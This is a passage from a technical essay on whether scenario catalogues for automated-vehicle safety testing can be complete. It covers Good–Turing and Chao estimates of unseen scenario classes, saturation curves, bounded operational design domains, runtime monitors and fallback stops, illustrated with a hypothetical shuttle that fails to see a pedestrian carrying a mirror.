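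The statistics also depend on whether failures are independent. Koopman's calculation spreads surprises evenly over the miles, but cars with identical software fail together. In an interview with Yoshida for *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, he considers a fleet of 1,000 cars, 98% of which handle a dead traffic light correctly. There will probably be no problem if the lights fail at one junction, but if they fail everywhere, 20 cars are in trouble at once, during an emergency. Similarly, the 7,000 crossings were much less informative than 7,000 crossings on separate days, because they all happened during one blackout.

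In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The defect was specific to faster roads, where the cars might slow for deep water without stopping. Flooding and a 40 mph limit were both known values, so here too a combination was missing.

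### Rare is not the same as severe

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. How much the missing mass matters for safety depends on how much harm the unseen events would do. Suppose unseen kinds make up 1% of a vehicle's surprises. If each does 100 times as much harm as a typical familiar surprise, they cause about half of all the harm. If each does a hundredth as much, they cause about 0.01%. A town could live with a heavy tail of surprises that caused only short delays.

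Waymo's overall record gives some support to the milder possibility. Rivers notes that the company puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. That figure includes any rare events its cars have met so far, but not disasters too rare to have happened yet. Koopman compares this to estimating a lottery's payouts from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will probably leave out the largest payout.

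There is some reason to expect the worst dangers to be in the tail. A danger that is both common and severe soon injures people, and then the company fixes it or a regulator stops the service. The severe dangers that remain are mostly rare. They can also look harmless in the records. The car in the San Antonio flood was empty, so a count of injuries leaves the incident out, although a passenger might have drowned.

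## What data can reveal about the scenarios a list has missed

Engineers can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability of kinds of event that nobody has observed, from the kinds they have observed exactly once. A similar calculation gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds. Both estimates rely on the list's own classes, so they can't detect a dimension that the list lacks.

### Counting the classes that occur once

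Suppose that the shuttle's engineers sort n recorded encounters into classes. Let f₁ be the number of classes that occur exactly once in the records, and f₂ the number that occur exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

M ≈ f₁ / n.

I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. To see why it works, imagine that an engineer takes one record at random out of the file and looks for its class among the rest. She fails to find it only if that class occurred exactly once in the file, which has a probability of f₁/n. If all encounters are independent draws from the same traffic, the removed record is statistically no different from the next encounter, so the next encounter has about the same chance of belonging to a class she hasn't seen.

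The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for f₀, the number of unseen classes. If a class turns up λ times on average in a file of this size, it turns up exactly k times with a probability of about e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!. Adding these probabilities over all classes gives the expected values

f₀ = Σ e^(−λ), f₁ = Σ λe^(−λ), 2f₂ = Σ λ²e^(−λ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, and therefore

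f₀ ≥ f₁² / 2f₂.

If n = 10,000, f₁ = 30 and f₂ = 10, the missing mass is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%, with a standard error of roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.07 percentage points. There are at least 900/20 = 45 unseen classes. If the shuttle has 1,000 encounters a day, about three will belong to a class that isn't in the file.

If there are exactly 45 unseen classes, each occurs about once in 15,000 encounters. But the same 0.3% could be spread over thousands of much rarer classes, and Chao's formula would still give 45. The missing mass is usually more useful for safety, because a list can lack thousands of classes and still cover nearly all encounters. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes a similar distinction in ISO 21448, where the size of the four areas represents the number of scenarios and not their risk.

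### Independent encounters in a stable world

Both estimates assume independent sampling and can be badly wrong without it. Suppose a software error saves every encounter twice. The file now has 20,000 records and no class occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the duplicates add no information. Ordinary recordings contain milder versions of this error. If a film crew occupies the straight street for an afternoon and the shuttle passes it eight times, one odd event appears in the data as eight occurrences of its class. The engineers can reduce the problem by counting each event once.

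The estimates also assume a stable world. The value f₁/n applies to encounters drawn from the same traffic as the records, so it does not account for a new kind of vehicle that goes on sale next month. It also applies only to the amount of data collected so far. How quickly it falls with further driving depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is.

Recording errors can make the missing mass look too large. If the perception software once mistakes a cyclist at the zebra crossing for a fast lorry, it may create a class that appears once in the file but never occurs on the street. If 15 of the 30 classes seen once are errors like this, the estimate should be 0.15% instead of 0.3%.

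### Borrowing from biology

Biologists use such methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In a master's thesis, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, Celin (2019) applied them to StreetWise, a scenario database belonging to the Dutch research organisation TNO. The recordings came from 20 people who drove a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort by day in dry weather.

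Celin divided the road around the car into 12 areas, using three lanes and four bands of distance that reached 15 metres ahead and behind. A class specified which of these areas contained another vehicle, for up to six vehicles. This makes the total number of classes a matter of arithmetic:

1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 + 792 + 924 = 2,510.

Celin could therefore compare the estimates with a known answer, which engineers normally can't do. The thesis uses three later estimators by Chao and co-workers, which allow for some classes being more common than others. The table also includes Chao's simpler lower bound, calculated from the thesis's counts.

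| | Up to three vehicles | Up to six vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Possible classes | 299 | 2,510 |
| Classes seen | 294 | 616 |
| Classes seen once (f₁) | 5 | 163 |
| Classes seen twice (f₂) | 12 | 77 |
| Chao's lower bound for the total | 295 | 789 |
| Celin's three estimates of the total | 295, 306, 307 | 1,182, 1,812, 4,494 |

The estimators did well when the data already contained nearly every class, and poorly when most classes were still missing. For six vehicles, their estimates of the database's completeness ranged from 13.5% to 51%, when the true figure was 24.5%. Celin suggests a sensible way to recognise that many classes are missing without knowing the true figure, which is to check whether f₁ and f₂ are still rising. They were still rising when the six-vehicle data ended, but had fallen almost to zero with three vehicles.

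With 23,412 scenes, the same database has an estimated missing mass, f₁/n, of 163/23,412, or about 0.7%. Three quarters of the possible classes were absent, but together they would make up less than 1% of scenes on that route. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because scenes from the same drive resemble one another and so aren't independent. Still, someone could describe the database as 24.5% complete or more than 99% complete, depending on whether they count classes or scenes.

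Celin also tried doubling the weight of classes with three or fewer vehicles, reasoning that injury crashes are more likely in free-flowing traffic. This raised completeness from 24.5% to 32.4% without any new data.

### Curves that level off

Many engineers prefer a saturation curve, which plots the number of different classes found against the amount of data. Its slope is the expected number of new classes per additional record, which is the missing mass. A flat curve therefore means much the same as a Good–Turing estimate close to zero.

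Glasmacher and colleagues tested whether a set of scenarios was complete using inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four urban intersections in Germany. Their set consisted of "base scenarios", which are elementary relations between one road user and another, such as following a vehicle ahead. They looked for moments to which no base scenario applied, since any such moment would show that the set was incomplete. They found 59,253 instances of base scenarios and no second without one. The curves for the number of types and for parameters such as starting speed also levelled off as more data was added, though some parameters needed more data than others.

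The paper uses the recordings only to demonstrate the method, and describes them as "far away from completeness" for any reasonable operational design domain. It adds that nobody can judge whether a curve is flat enough without knowing how often the scenarios occur and how much confidence the safety argument needs.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a second counts as covered if at least one base scenario applies to it. If one car is following another when a ladder slides off a parked van, that second counts as covered because of the two cars. Glasmacher and colleagues also describe a more demanding check, which is to reconstruct each recorded movement from the parameters on the list and compare it with the original. An earlier evaluation had found only small deviations, but Glasmacher and colleagues couldn't say whether these were acceptable, because that depends on the vehicle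 and they had assumed a generic one.

They also cite earlier work by Lukas Hartjen and others that observed saturation in recorded driving manoeuvres. How soon such a curve levels off depends on how broadly the manoeuvres are defined. *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, by Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues, sets out a catalogue in which every vehicle is always accelerating, keeping its speed, decelerating or reversing. A curve for these four classes would level off after a few minutes of city driving. But their model of a single right turn by an oncoming car has 13 parameters, and no realistic amount of driving would fill a 13-dimensional space.

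They also suggest that a finite set of scenarios might be suitable for testing common situations once it covers an agreed percentage of urban traffic. Engineers can estimate this percentage from test drives, but it has the same weakness as the curve.

In the doctoral thesis *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, Ries tries to avoid choosing the classes in advance. An algorithm groups similar stretches of recorded driving, and each group becomes a scenario. This makes the result depend less on experts, whose judgement Ries considers prone to bias. Ries then estimates how many scenarios are still unknown, and evaluates the approach on simulated data and on recordings of a real urban intersection. However, the algorithm can compare only what the recordings contain, and someone still has to decide what makes two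 stretches similar.

### The same data with one dimension fewer

Suppose the 10,000 encounters with f₁ = 30 and f₂ = 10 come from the shuttle's loop, and the engineers described them along six dimensions. They added the sixth, "carrying something that hides the body", after the afternoon with the mirror. If they delete that dimension and count again, classes that differed only in what a person was carrying merge, and f₁ might fall to 2 and f₂ to 5.

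Although nothing has changed on the street, the estimated missing mass drops from 0.3% to 0.02%, and Chao's lower bound drops from 45 unseen classes to less than one. The saturation curve, which was still climbing, is now almost flat.

Deleting a dimension can never raise the Good–Turing estimate. The deletion merges classes, and a merged class that occurs exactly once must contain exactly one original class that occurred once. Merging therefore can't increase f₁, and n stays the same. Engineers who never thought of the dimension get the same reassuring estimate as engineers who deleted it, but they have no earlier count to compare it with.

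The estimator is working correctly here. It estimates the probability that the next encounter will fall into a new cell, and the man with the mirror falls into an existing one. That cell holds perhaps 2,000 people who crossed the straight street at walking pace on a dry day. The shuttle may already have met him and recorded him as an ordinary pedestrian.

Celin's program could lose information in this way. It represents only three lanes, so on a four-lane road it counts vehicles in the leftmost lane as if they were in the next lane to the right. Celin acknowledges that different classes would then look the same. Neither f₁ nor the saturation curve would show that the fourth lane was missing, however much data TNO collected.

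Engineers can correct such an omission later if they keep the original recordings. StreetWise stores data about objects, such as their type, position and speed, instead of raw sensor data. This saves space and makes the data less sensitive, but engineers who later learned about mirrors could not search the database for them.

Statistical methods are more useful for finding missing combinations of known features. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines features in formal logic, so that a program can work out the possible combinations and report those that never occur in the recordings. With n independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ combinations. In the paper's example, a car at a T-junction either turns left or drives straight on, with or without oncoming traffic and with or without a crossing pedestrian. That makes eight combinations, so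 one recording covers 12.5% of them. Reporting the missing combinations could be valuable, since several of Waymo's failures involved familiar things in an unfamiliar combination.

Another way to fill gaps is to generate the missing scenarios. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) creates synthetic critical motorway scenarios by sampling from recorded ones, to find ones that are both unknown and unsafe. The method can produce situations no test vehicle has met, but it can't vary a property that the recordings don't describe.

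### Conflicts that no listed factor explains

To discover a missing dimension, engineers need information that doesn't depend on the list. Near misses are a good source because a program can detect them from movements alone, whatever their cause, for example by calculating how hard a driver would have had to brake to avoid a collision.

*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* bases a test of completeness on this idea. Engineers collect traffic conflicts and check each one for known criticality phenomena, such as occlusion. If none explains the conflict, they have evidence of a new phenomenon and can look for it. Unexplained conflicts should become less frequent as the catalogue improves, and Westhofen and colleagues treat this decline as the sign of completeness.

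The method could work well for the mirror. If the shuttle braked very late for someone moving at walking pace, in dry weather and full daylight, and nothing on the list explained it, an engineer could watch the video and see why.

It works much less well when known phenomena are present nearly all the time. When Westhofen and colleagues ran their program on 16 excerpts from the inD recordings, three minutes of traffic in total, it found 114,922 instances of known phenomena, or 628 per scene. Most were cases where a road user couldn't see lane markings or other infrastructure. They acknowledge that such high numbers raise doubts about whether their definitions are specific enough. With that many instances, almost any conflict will have a known phenomenon nearby, whether or not that phenomenon helped cause it.

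The share of conflicts that look unexplained can be far lower than the share whose cause is missing from the catalogue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of conflicts have a cause that isn't in the catalogue, but 99% of all scenes contain at least one phenomenon that is. If the two are independent, only 1% of that 20%, or 0.2% of conflicts, will look unexplained.

A better rule is to accept a phenomenon as an explanation only if it is more common in conflicts than elsewhere. For example, in the inD excerpts, the program found eight pairs of a car and a pedestrian with intersecting paths, and an occlusion occurred in seven of them. But an occlusion also occurred in 846 of the 1,378 other pairs. The correlation was only 0.04, and eight pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion.

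*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for missing factors in a vehicle's perception and tries to separate randomness from lack of knowledge. When the data don't fit the existing model, it adds a new triggering condition instead of rejecting the model. This is a reasonable way to represent that something is missing, but an engineer still has to work out what the new condition corresponds to on the street.

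### Different outcomes in the same cell

A missing dimension matters only if the risk varies within a cell, so engineers can also look for that variation directly. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on road images from a large American dataset. It found 65.3% of 24,650 people overall, but that average hid how much the rate varied with weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of people in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

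Herd and colleagues could divide the dataset by weather and time of day because it already had labels for both. They assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each cell. It would be useful to test that assumption without knowing which factor might be missing.

Counting failures can't reveal a missed scenario if each encounter happens only once. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect 1% of the 2,000 pedestrians in one cell. Every pedestrian may have a 1% chance of going undetected, or each may have a 1% chance of carrying something that makes the shuttle certain to miss them, while it detects everyone else. The number of failures has the same probability distribution in both cases, so no amount of counting can distinguish them.

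Replaying failures can show whether a list of scenarios has missed something that causes them. Suppose pedestrian-detection software fails to detect some of the pedestrians in a listed scenario. Engineers could take the sensor data from each failed encounter and run it through the software ten more times, with small random changes in noise and timing. If every pedestrian has a 1% chance of going undetected, most of the failures won't happen again. If the cause is something the pedestrian was carrying, such as a mirror, the software will fail all ten times. The engineers would then know that these encounters have something in common, or at least something persistent, that the list's description of the scenario doesn't record. They should use the original sensor data because a simulation rebuilt from that description would leave out the mirror.

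The engineers can also sort the failures by details that the shuttle logs anyway, such as the exact place and date. Suppose that 12 of the 20 failures in the cell happened within 50 metres of a furniture shop, where only 10% of the cell's encounters take place. The probability of 12 or more by chance is below one in ten million. The engineers now know to look for the cause near the shop, even though the shop itself doesn't confuse the shuttle. This is Salmon's test of homogeneity, applied to whatever information is available. It has to allow for the number of details examined, since testing 1,000 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% threshold will produce about 50 false alarms.

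A language model that can interpret video could extend the search beyond the logged details. It would describe every encounter in ordinary words, and the engineers would look for words that are unusually common among the failures. If "mirror" appeared in three of the 20 descriptions of failures and in none of the other 1,980, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in a million. The engineers wouldn't need to have thought of mirrors beforehand, but the model would have to mention the mirror, and it might describe other details instead, such as the colour of the man's shoes.

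Each dimension that engineers add this way leaves less data in each cell. Herd and colleagues had only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so their estimate of the detection rate ranges from 22% to 28% depending on their prior assumptions. They had only one case of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. Engineers may therefore find the right dimension but have too little data to tell how dangerous it is.

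All these methods start from at least one failure or near miss. If someone carries a mirror across the street once in ten million encounters, a single shuttle with 1,000 encounters a day would take about 27 years to meet such a person. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles in similar towns would do so about every ten days. The engineers could pool the recordings if the shuttles have the same sensors and software, since a mirror that one version can't handle may cause no trouble for another.

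## Whether a list can be complete for a bounded operating domain

Engineers could restrict where a shuttle runs so that nobody can carry a mirror in front of it, instead of waiting for a fleet to encounter a man with a mirror and adding him to the list, which is slow. On this view, the list only has to cover what can happen where the system is allowed to run. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes the target environment as open and highly complex, but adds that the operational design domain (ODD) sets the boundaries within which the system has to work properly.

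This reply works well for a lift. Nobody calls the engineers' list of scenarios incomplete for leaving out cyclists, because walls and doors keep the cyclists in the street out of the shaft. If something does go wrong, the lift can nearly always stop.

### Fences and descriptions

The SAE J3016 definition of an ODD introduces its examples with "including, but not limited to", so it does not fix how many kinds of conditions can limit a domain. The definition covers the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", which may differ from those the vehicle encounters. ASAM, which has proposed a language called OpenODD for writing ODDs, therefore distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, the world as it is, and expects the two to differ in most cases.

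How far a bounded domain differs from an open world depends on what enforces its boundary. A domain is closed by construction if barriers, or people who control the entrances, keep other things out, as in a fenced guideway, a sealed tunnel or a controlled warehouse. It is closed only by description if a document states limits that nothing enforces. "Dry motorways in daylight" is such a domain, since rain can start when the vehicle is halfway between two exits.

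Suppose the shuttle's engineers add "no large reflective objects" to their ODD. The man with the mirror doesn't know about the rule and still crosses the straight street. Now suppose the town puts the shuttle on a fenced guideway with doors at the platforms. The fence stops him, and it would also stop him if he were carrying a sofa or something that nobody has invented yet. It blocks anything too big to get through, so its builders didn't have to think of mirrors. Construction can succeed where description fails mainly because a description can exclude only what its vocabulary can express.

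*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (Connected Places Catapult, 2020) calls an ODD for a highly automated vehicle "reasonable" if it contains only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. A motorway ODD that excludes being overtaken fails this test, because another driver could overtake at any moment. An ODD that excludes cyclists may pass if the vehicle keeps to roads with restricted access. By the same test, the engineers can reasonably exclude mirrors from an ODD for the guideway, but not from one for the straight street.

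Closure by construction is a matter of degree. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes a domain for photographs of a part, in which experts limit the image's brightness, the part's rotation (between −30° and +30°) and its displacement (up to 5 millimetres). A clamp that holds the part and a lamp that lights it can enforce all three limits, but a fingerprint on the lens could still spoil the photograph without breaking any of them.

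A warehouse also has the advantage that its manager decides what comes in. If she wants to stock mirrors, she can test the robots with mirrors first. Like Reiter's airline, which decides which flights exist, she can keep her list up to date however much the world outside changes.

### Complete by definition

An easier way to make a list complete for its domain is to exclude from the domain everything the ODD doesn't list. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, calls such an ODD restrictive, and calls an ODD permissive if it lists only what is outside. The man with the mirror is outside a restrictive ODD because nobody listed mirrors, but his status under a permissive one is undefined because the vocabulary has no word for what he is carrying. Connected Places Catapult considers the restrictive reading closer to the SAE definition, because developers are unlikely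 to have designed a system for a feature they didn't foresee.

A regulator can learn from a restrictive ODD what the developers have promised. But the ODD makes the list complete by adopting a rule about whatever is missing, much as the closed-world assumption does for a database. The shuttle would leave its domain, without detecting that it had, whenever somebody brought an unlisted kind of thing onto the street, which might happen several times a day. The unknown hazardous scenarios would now be called departures from the domain, but the man would be as hard to see as before.

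The rule can even remove useful tests. Suppose the standard vocabulary later gains a word for mirrors. A restrictive ODD written before then doesn't mention mirrors, so it now excludes them. If the engineers search a scenario database for tests that fit the ODD, the search will skip every test with a mirror, though the shuttle may still meet one.

ASAM treats the completeness of an ODD as relative to a reference, because the open context makes absolute completeness impossible. Engineers can make sure that a description places every attribute in its vocabulary either inside or outside the domain, but ASAM accepts that the vocabulary can never be exhaustive.

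### A structured argument for completeness

Glasmacher and colleagues attempt something harder than a definition. They set out how engineers could argue, step by step, that a scenario concept is complete for a stated domain and system. They use goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram in which safety engineers show which claims support which. The argument works as follows:

1. The top goal is that the scenario concept is complete.
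2. Engineers divide this goal into subgoals, following the six layers of the standard model. In layer 4, for example, the claim that the concept defines all dynamic elements rests on claims about "base scenarios", each relating the vehicle to one other road user, and about combinations of them.
3. For each division they state a strategy, which is a reason to think that meeting the subgoals would meet the goal.
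4. They then state a counter-hypothesis, such as "the base scenarios are incompletely defined", and look for evidence. If the evidence confirms it, either the strategy is inadequate or the concept is incomplete. If the evidence refutes it, the strategy stands.

Regulators, simulation engineers, customers and others can raise further concerns, which the engineers break down in the same way.

The evidence can come from knowledge, such as expert surveys and the known limits of the system's sensors, or from data. Recordings can contain situations that fit no category, and simulations can show how strongly the results depend on a parameter. The paper uses both knowledge and data for the base scenarios. An ontology generates every meaningful combination of certain abstract properties of traffic, and every second of the inD recordings contained at least one base scenario.

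This structure is better than simply asserting that experts have thought of everything, because a critic can point to the exact step she doubts. But refuting the counter-hypothesis doesn't prove the base scenarios complete, since a single unclassifiable second would still show that they aren't, however many seconds have been classified. The argument from the ontology also depends on the abstract properties being complete, which is another subgoal. Glasmacher and colleagues themselves say that argumentation can't identify unforeseen scenarios, and that doing so requires outside input.

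The division into layers also assumes that the six layers can hold every element of a scenario. Even if that is true, only the classification is exhaustive. A man carrying a mirror would fit in layer 4, for example, but someone still has to think of including him.

Their worked example reaches its goal more easily because they assumed a generic system that reacts only to how other road users move. Its behaviour can be written as

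u = g(x₁, …, xₖ),

where u is what the system does and xᵢ is the path of the i-th road user. Mirrors, coats and costumes can't affect u, because g takes no input that describes them. In any two situations with the same paths, the system does the same thing. As far as its reactions are concerned, the dimensions are complete by assumption, and the engineers are left with the more tractable job of covering the possible paths. (The outcome can still depend on other things, such as how well the tyres grip.)

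In effect, they have restricted the system's inputs rather than the street. Somebody could build something close to this in a warehouse, where every person and vehicle would wear a radio tag that reports its position and the robots would steer by the tags alone. The robots would then treat a tagged man with a mirror like any other pedestrian. They could not detect an untagged visitor, so the warehouse would need a gate that admits nobody without a tag. The town can't put such a gate on the straight street, so the shuttle there has to work out everyone's path from its camera and lidar, and the mirror interferes with that step.

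### A boundary drawn in the same words

When a domain is closed only by description, engineers write its boundary in the same vocabulary that may be inadequate. If the shuttle's vocabulary can't distinguish the man with the mirror from other pedestrians, no boundary written in that vocabulary can exclude him without excluding them too.

More careful methods of drawing the boundary don't remove this problem. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops an ODD for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back to conditions like fog, rain, lighting, the angle of the sun and speed. It gives each condition measurable limits and adjusts them using simulation results. While driving, the car measures these conditions and computes how far to trust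 its object detector. This could be very useful in thick fog, but a mirror could still mislead the detector on a dry, bright afternoon when every condition on the list is favourable.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from recorded operation instead of expert judgement. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The degree to which a new condition x belongs to the domain is

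α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If three records near x have values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then α(x) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. The condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold set using further recordings.

This method can catch an unrecorded combination of individually common values, such as deep water on a fast road. That is a considerable advantage, since many of Waymo's failures involved such combinations. But engineers have to choose the parameters before they can place any record. The man with the mirror has the same values for those parameters as hundreds of recorded pedestrians, so the method puts him well inside the domain.

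*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. In most cases, developers use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating domain but can train a model on examples. An argument that relies on a full specification is therefore hardest to make for the systems that most need it. The paper adds that the limits of an ODD don't always match the limits of the data that matter to a learned component. The straight street can be dry and sunny, as the ODD requires, while the camera image is unlike anything in the training data.

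### Noticing that the vehicle has left

Things also enter a domain from outside. A tree can fall across the guideway's fence, and a tunnel can flood. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, call exits from the ODD "inevitable" in an open context. They sketch an argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, using automated trucks that run between logistics hubs. The argument needs three claims to be true:

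- The truck correctly determines the value of each ODD parameter, such as the type of road and the amount of snowfall.
- It recognises an exit when a value is outside the permitted range.
- It then carries out a manoeuvre that brings it to a safer state, usually a stop.

After deployment, the developers would monitor such claims, for example by tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall. Loba and colleagues recognize that a truck that misses heavy snow is in weather it can't tolerate, with nothing to trigger a stop.

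A condition that nobody listed is worse, because all three claims can be true. When the shuttle approaches the man with the mirror, it correctly reports a straight street and no snow. No value is out of range, so it has no exit to recognise and no manoeuvre to perform. (Loba and colleagues present the third claim as one that was missing from the framework they started with, and had to be added. Arguments about completeness can have gaps too.)

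The earlier bound on risk can be extended to include exits. Let q be the probability that an encounter falls outside the domain, d the probability that the vehicle notices, and f the probability that its response then prevents harm. If r, ε and δ now describe encounters inside the domain,

P(harm) ≤ r + ε + δ + q(1 − df).

The last term is a worst case in which every unnoticed exit causes harm. If q is 1 in 10,000, d is 99% and f is 99.9%, the term is about 1.1 in a million. But engineers can measure d only for kinds of exit they know about. If one exit in 20 comes from an unlisted condition that the shuttle never notices, the true d is about 94%, and the term rises to about 6 in a million.

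If a fence reduces q to 1 in 10 million, the term can't exceed 1 in 10 million even if the shuttle never detects anything. Engineers can also estimate q much more easily for a fence, because an alarm on it counts whatever crosses, including things nobody listed. Nobody can count exits through unlisted conditions this way on an open street.

### Checks that don't depend on the list

Engineers can improve d by giving the vehicle checks that don't share the list's omissions. Poddey and colleagues call these checks assumption monitors and want developers to keep them outside the model they check. A monitor that finds a deviation can make the vehicle reduce its functions or stop safely, and can alert the developers before anyone is hurt.

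An attacker can place a mirror at the roadside so that a vehicle's lidar records a phantom obstacle in its path. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that removes these phantoms by looking for large flat surfaces and the points that appear to lie behind them. A lidar pulse can't pass through an opaque board, so any such point must be a reflection. Reflected points should also be dimmer than usual, because the light strikes the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. On nine recordings of real attacks, the program removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points.

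The physics behind the check applies to any reflected object, so nobody has to list the objects. But Bouferroum and colleagues built the check after one of them, Selma Yahia, had demonstrated the attack in earlier joint work, so they already knew to include mirrors. They also assume a flat mirror that stays still, and they exclude mirrors that hide an object. The man on the straight street falls outside both limits because he is moving and his mirror hides him.

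A more general check might be to stop unless the lidar detects the road surface ahead. This would work for a sofa, a fallen tree, or a coat that absorbs infrared light, even if nobody had anticipated them. It could still fail for the mirror, because an upright mirror on a level street reflects the road in front of it, and the lidar records those reflections as level road continuing behind the glass.

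A monitor that checks whether a vehicle is still within its operational design domain (ODD) works only under certain conditions. Connected Places Catapult notes that a vehicle may fail to detect that it has left its ODD if the cause is outside the monitor's specification, such as an asteroid landing on a highway. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs from their comparison, partly because such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

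This apparently endless regress need not be serious, because the conditions for a contact switch in a bumper are far simpler than those for recognising a pedestrian, and an unlisted condition does harm only if it defeats the driving software and every monitor together. Still, a single object, such as an upright mirror, can defeat several checks at once. Poddey and colleagues allow that some errors may escape both tests and monitors, and that developers will discover these only through an unacceptable loss.

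### Stopping and asking for help

A vehicle can respond to leaving its operating domain without understanding why it left, as long as it notices. It can aim for what SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Like McCarthy's life jackets, stopping helps with many problems that nobody has listed.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. In simulations for *MirrorGuard*, an unprotected car halted for a phantom, and the car behind ran into it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier simulations in which a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the assumptions used, this fallback could be unsafe. A guideway makes stopping much safer, because the operator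 can keep the next shuttle far enough back. Building a guideway therefore improves f as well as q.

A remote assistant watching the shuttle's video would probably understand the mirror at once, as the woman at the bus stop did. But remote assistants usually help only after the vehicle sends a request, so they can't help if the shuttle doesn't detect that it has left its operating domain. They can also be wrong, like the remote worker in Austin who told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off.

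Brettin and colleagues identify a further problem with using remote help to extend a domain. Suppose a vehicle reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can't control the vehicle and the automated system is in conditions it can't handle, so neither can be relied on to stop it safely. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting the whole domain, including the part with remote help, to places where a separate onboard system can still bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This rule is sensible for known hazards such as roadworks, but an engineer who applies it still needs another list, of the conditions in which that onboard system works.

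### Listing what the vehicle must do

Engineers could list what the vehicle must be able to do instead of what the world may contain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for urban roads and five for hubs, which are fenced-in or otherwise delimited facilities where vehicles queue and dock at low speed. The behaviours include keeping a following distance, turning left across traffic and aligning with a loading bay. Combining a behaviour with particular conditions and a success criterion gives a testable "competency", such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap.

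A list of vehicle behaviours can be short because a vehicle can do only a few things with its steering and brakes. A shuttle needs no separate behaviour for a man with a mirror, since it only has to stop for him as it would for anyone else.

But each behaviour has a trigger, which is a state of the ODD, a request from the navigation system or something the vehicle has detected. A shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian won't start the behaviour for avoiding one, however well it performs that behaviour in tests. Shinde and colleagues also derive their behaviours from the six-layer model and vary the tests along its parameters, so a dimension missing from the model could also be missing from the triggers. They say that their taxonomy isn't complete.

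### Where the reply succeeds

The bounded-domain reply is strongest where somebody physically controls what enters and the vehicle can stop safely almost anywhere. Real domains meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Domain | What controls entry | Is stopping nearly always safe? | Can a list be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tunnel with platform doors | Walls and doors | Yes, except in emergencies such as fire | Yes, for practical purposes |
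| Warehouse closed to the public | Staff at the entrances | Yes | Yes, while staff also control new goods and equipment |
| Fenced freight yard | A fence and a gate, but no roof | Usually | Nearly, if weather and animals get separate treatment |
| Dry motorway in daylight | Mostly law and custom | No | No, only relative to a chosen vocabulary |
| The shuttle's town loop | Almost nothing | Usually, at low speed | No, only relative to a chosen vocabulary |

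"Complete" here means that the barriers make unlisted events too rare to matter, though such events can still happen. Engineers also have to maintain the barriers and test the vehicle against everything the barriers let in, including combinations. A warehouse that sells mirrors, for example, has the same problem as the street until someone tests the robot with a mirror.

A written ODD is still useful for the last two domains. It can keep the shuttle out of snow and off fast roads, and the public can learn from it what the developers have tested. But it can't show that the remaining conditions contain no unlisted danger, so the developers would have to argue that the risk from such dangers is acceptably low.

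The shuttle's route contains both kinds of domain. Inside the depot, staff control who walks about and what they carry, so a list of scenarios could be complete in the practical sense. Outside the gate, the engineers would have to fence the whole loop to make the same claim, which would stop residents from crossing the street.

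## Whether an acceptable residual risk can replace completeness

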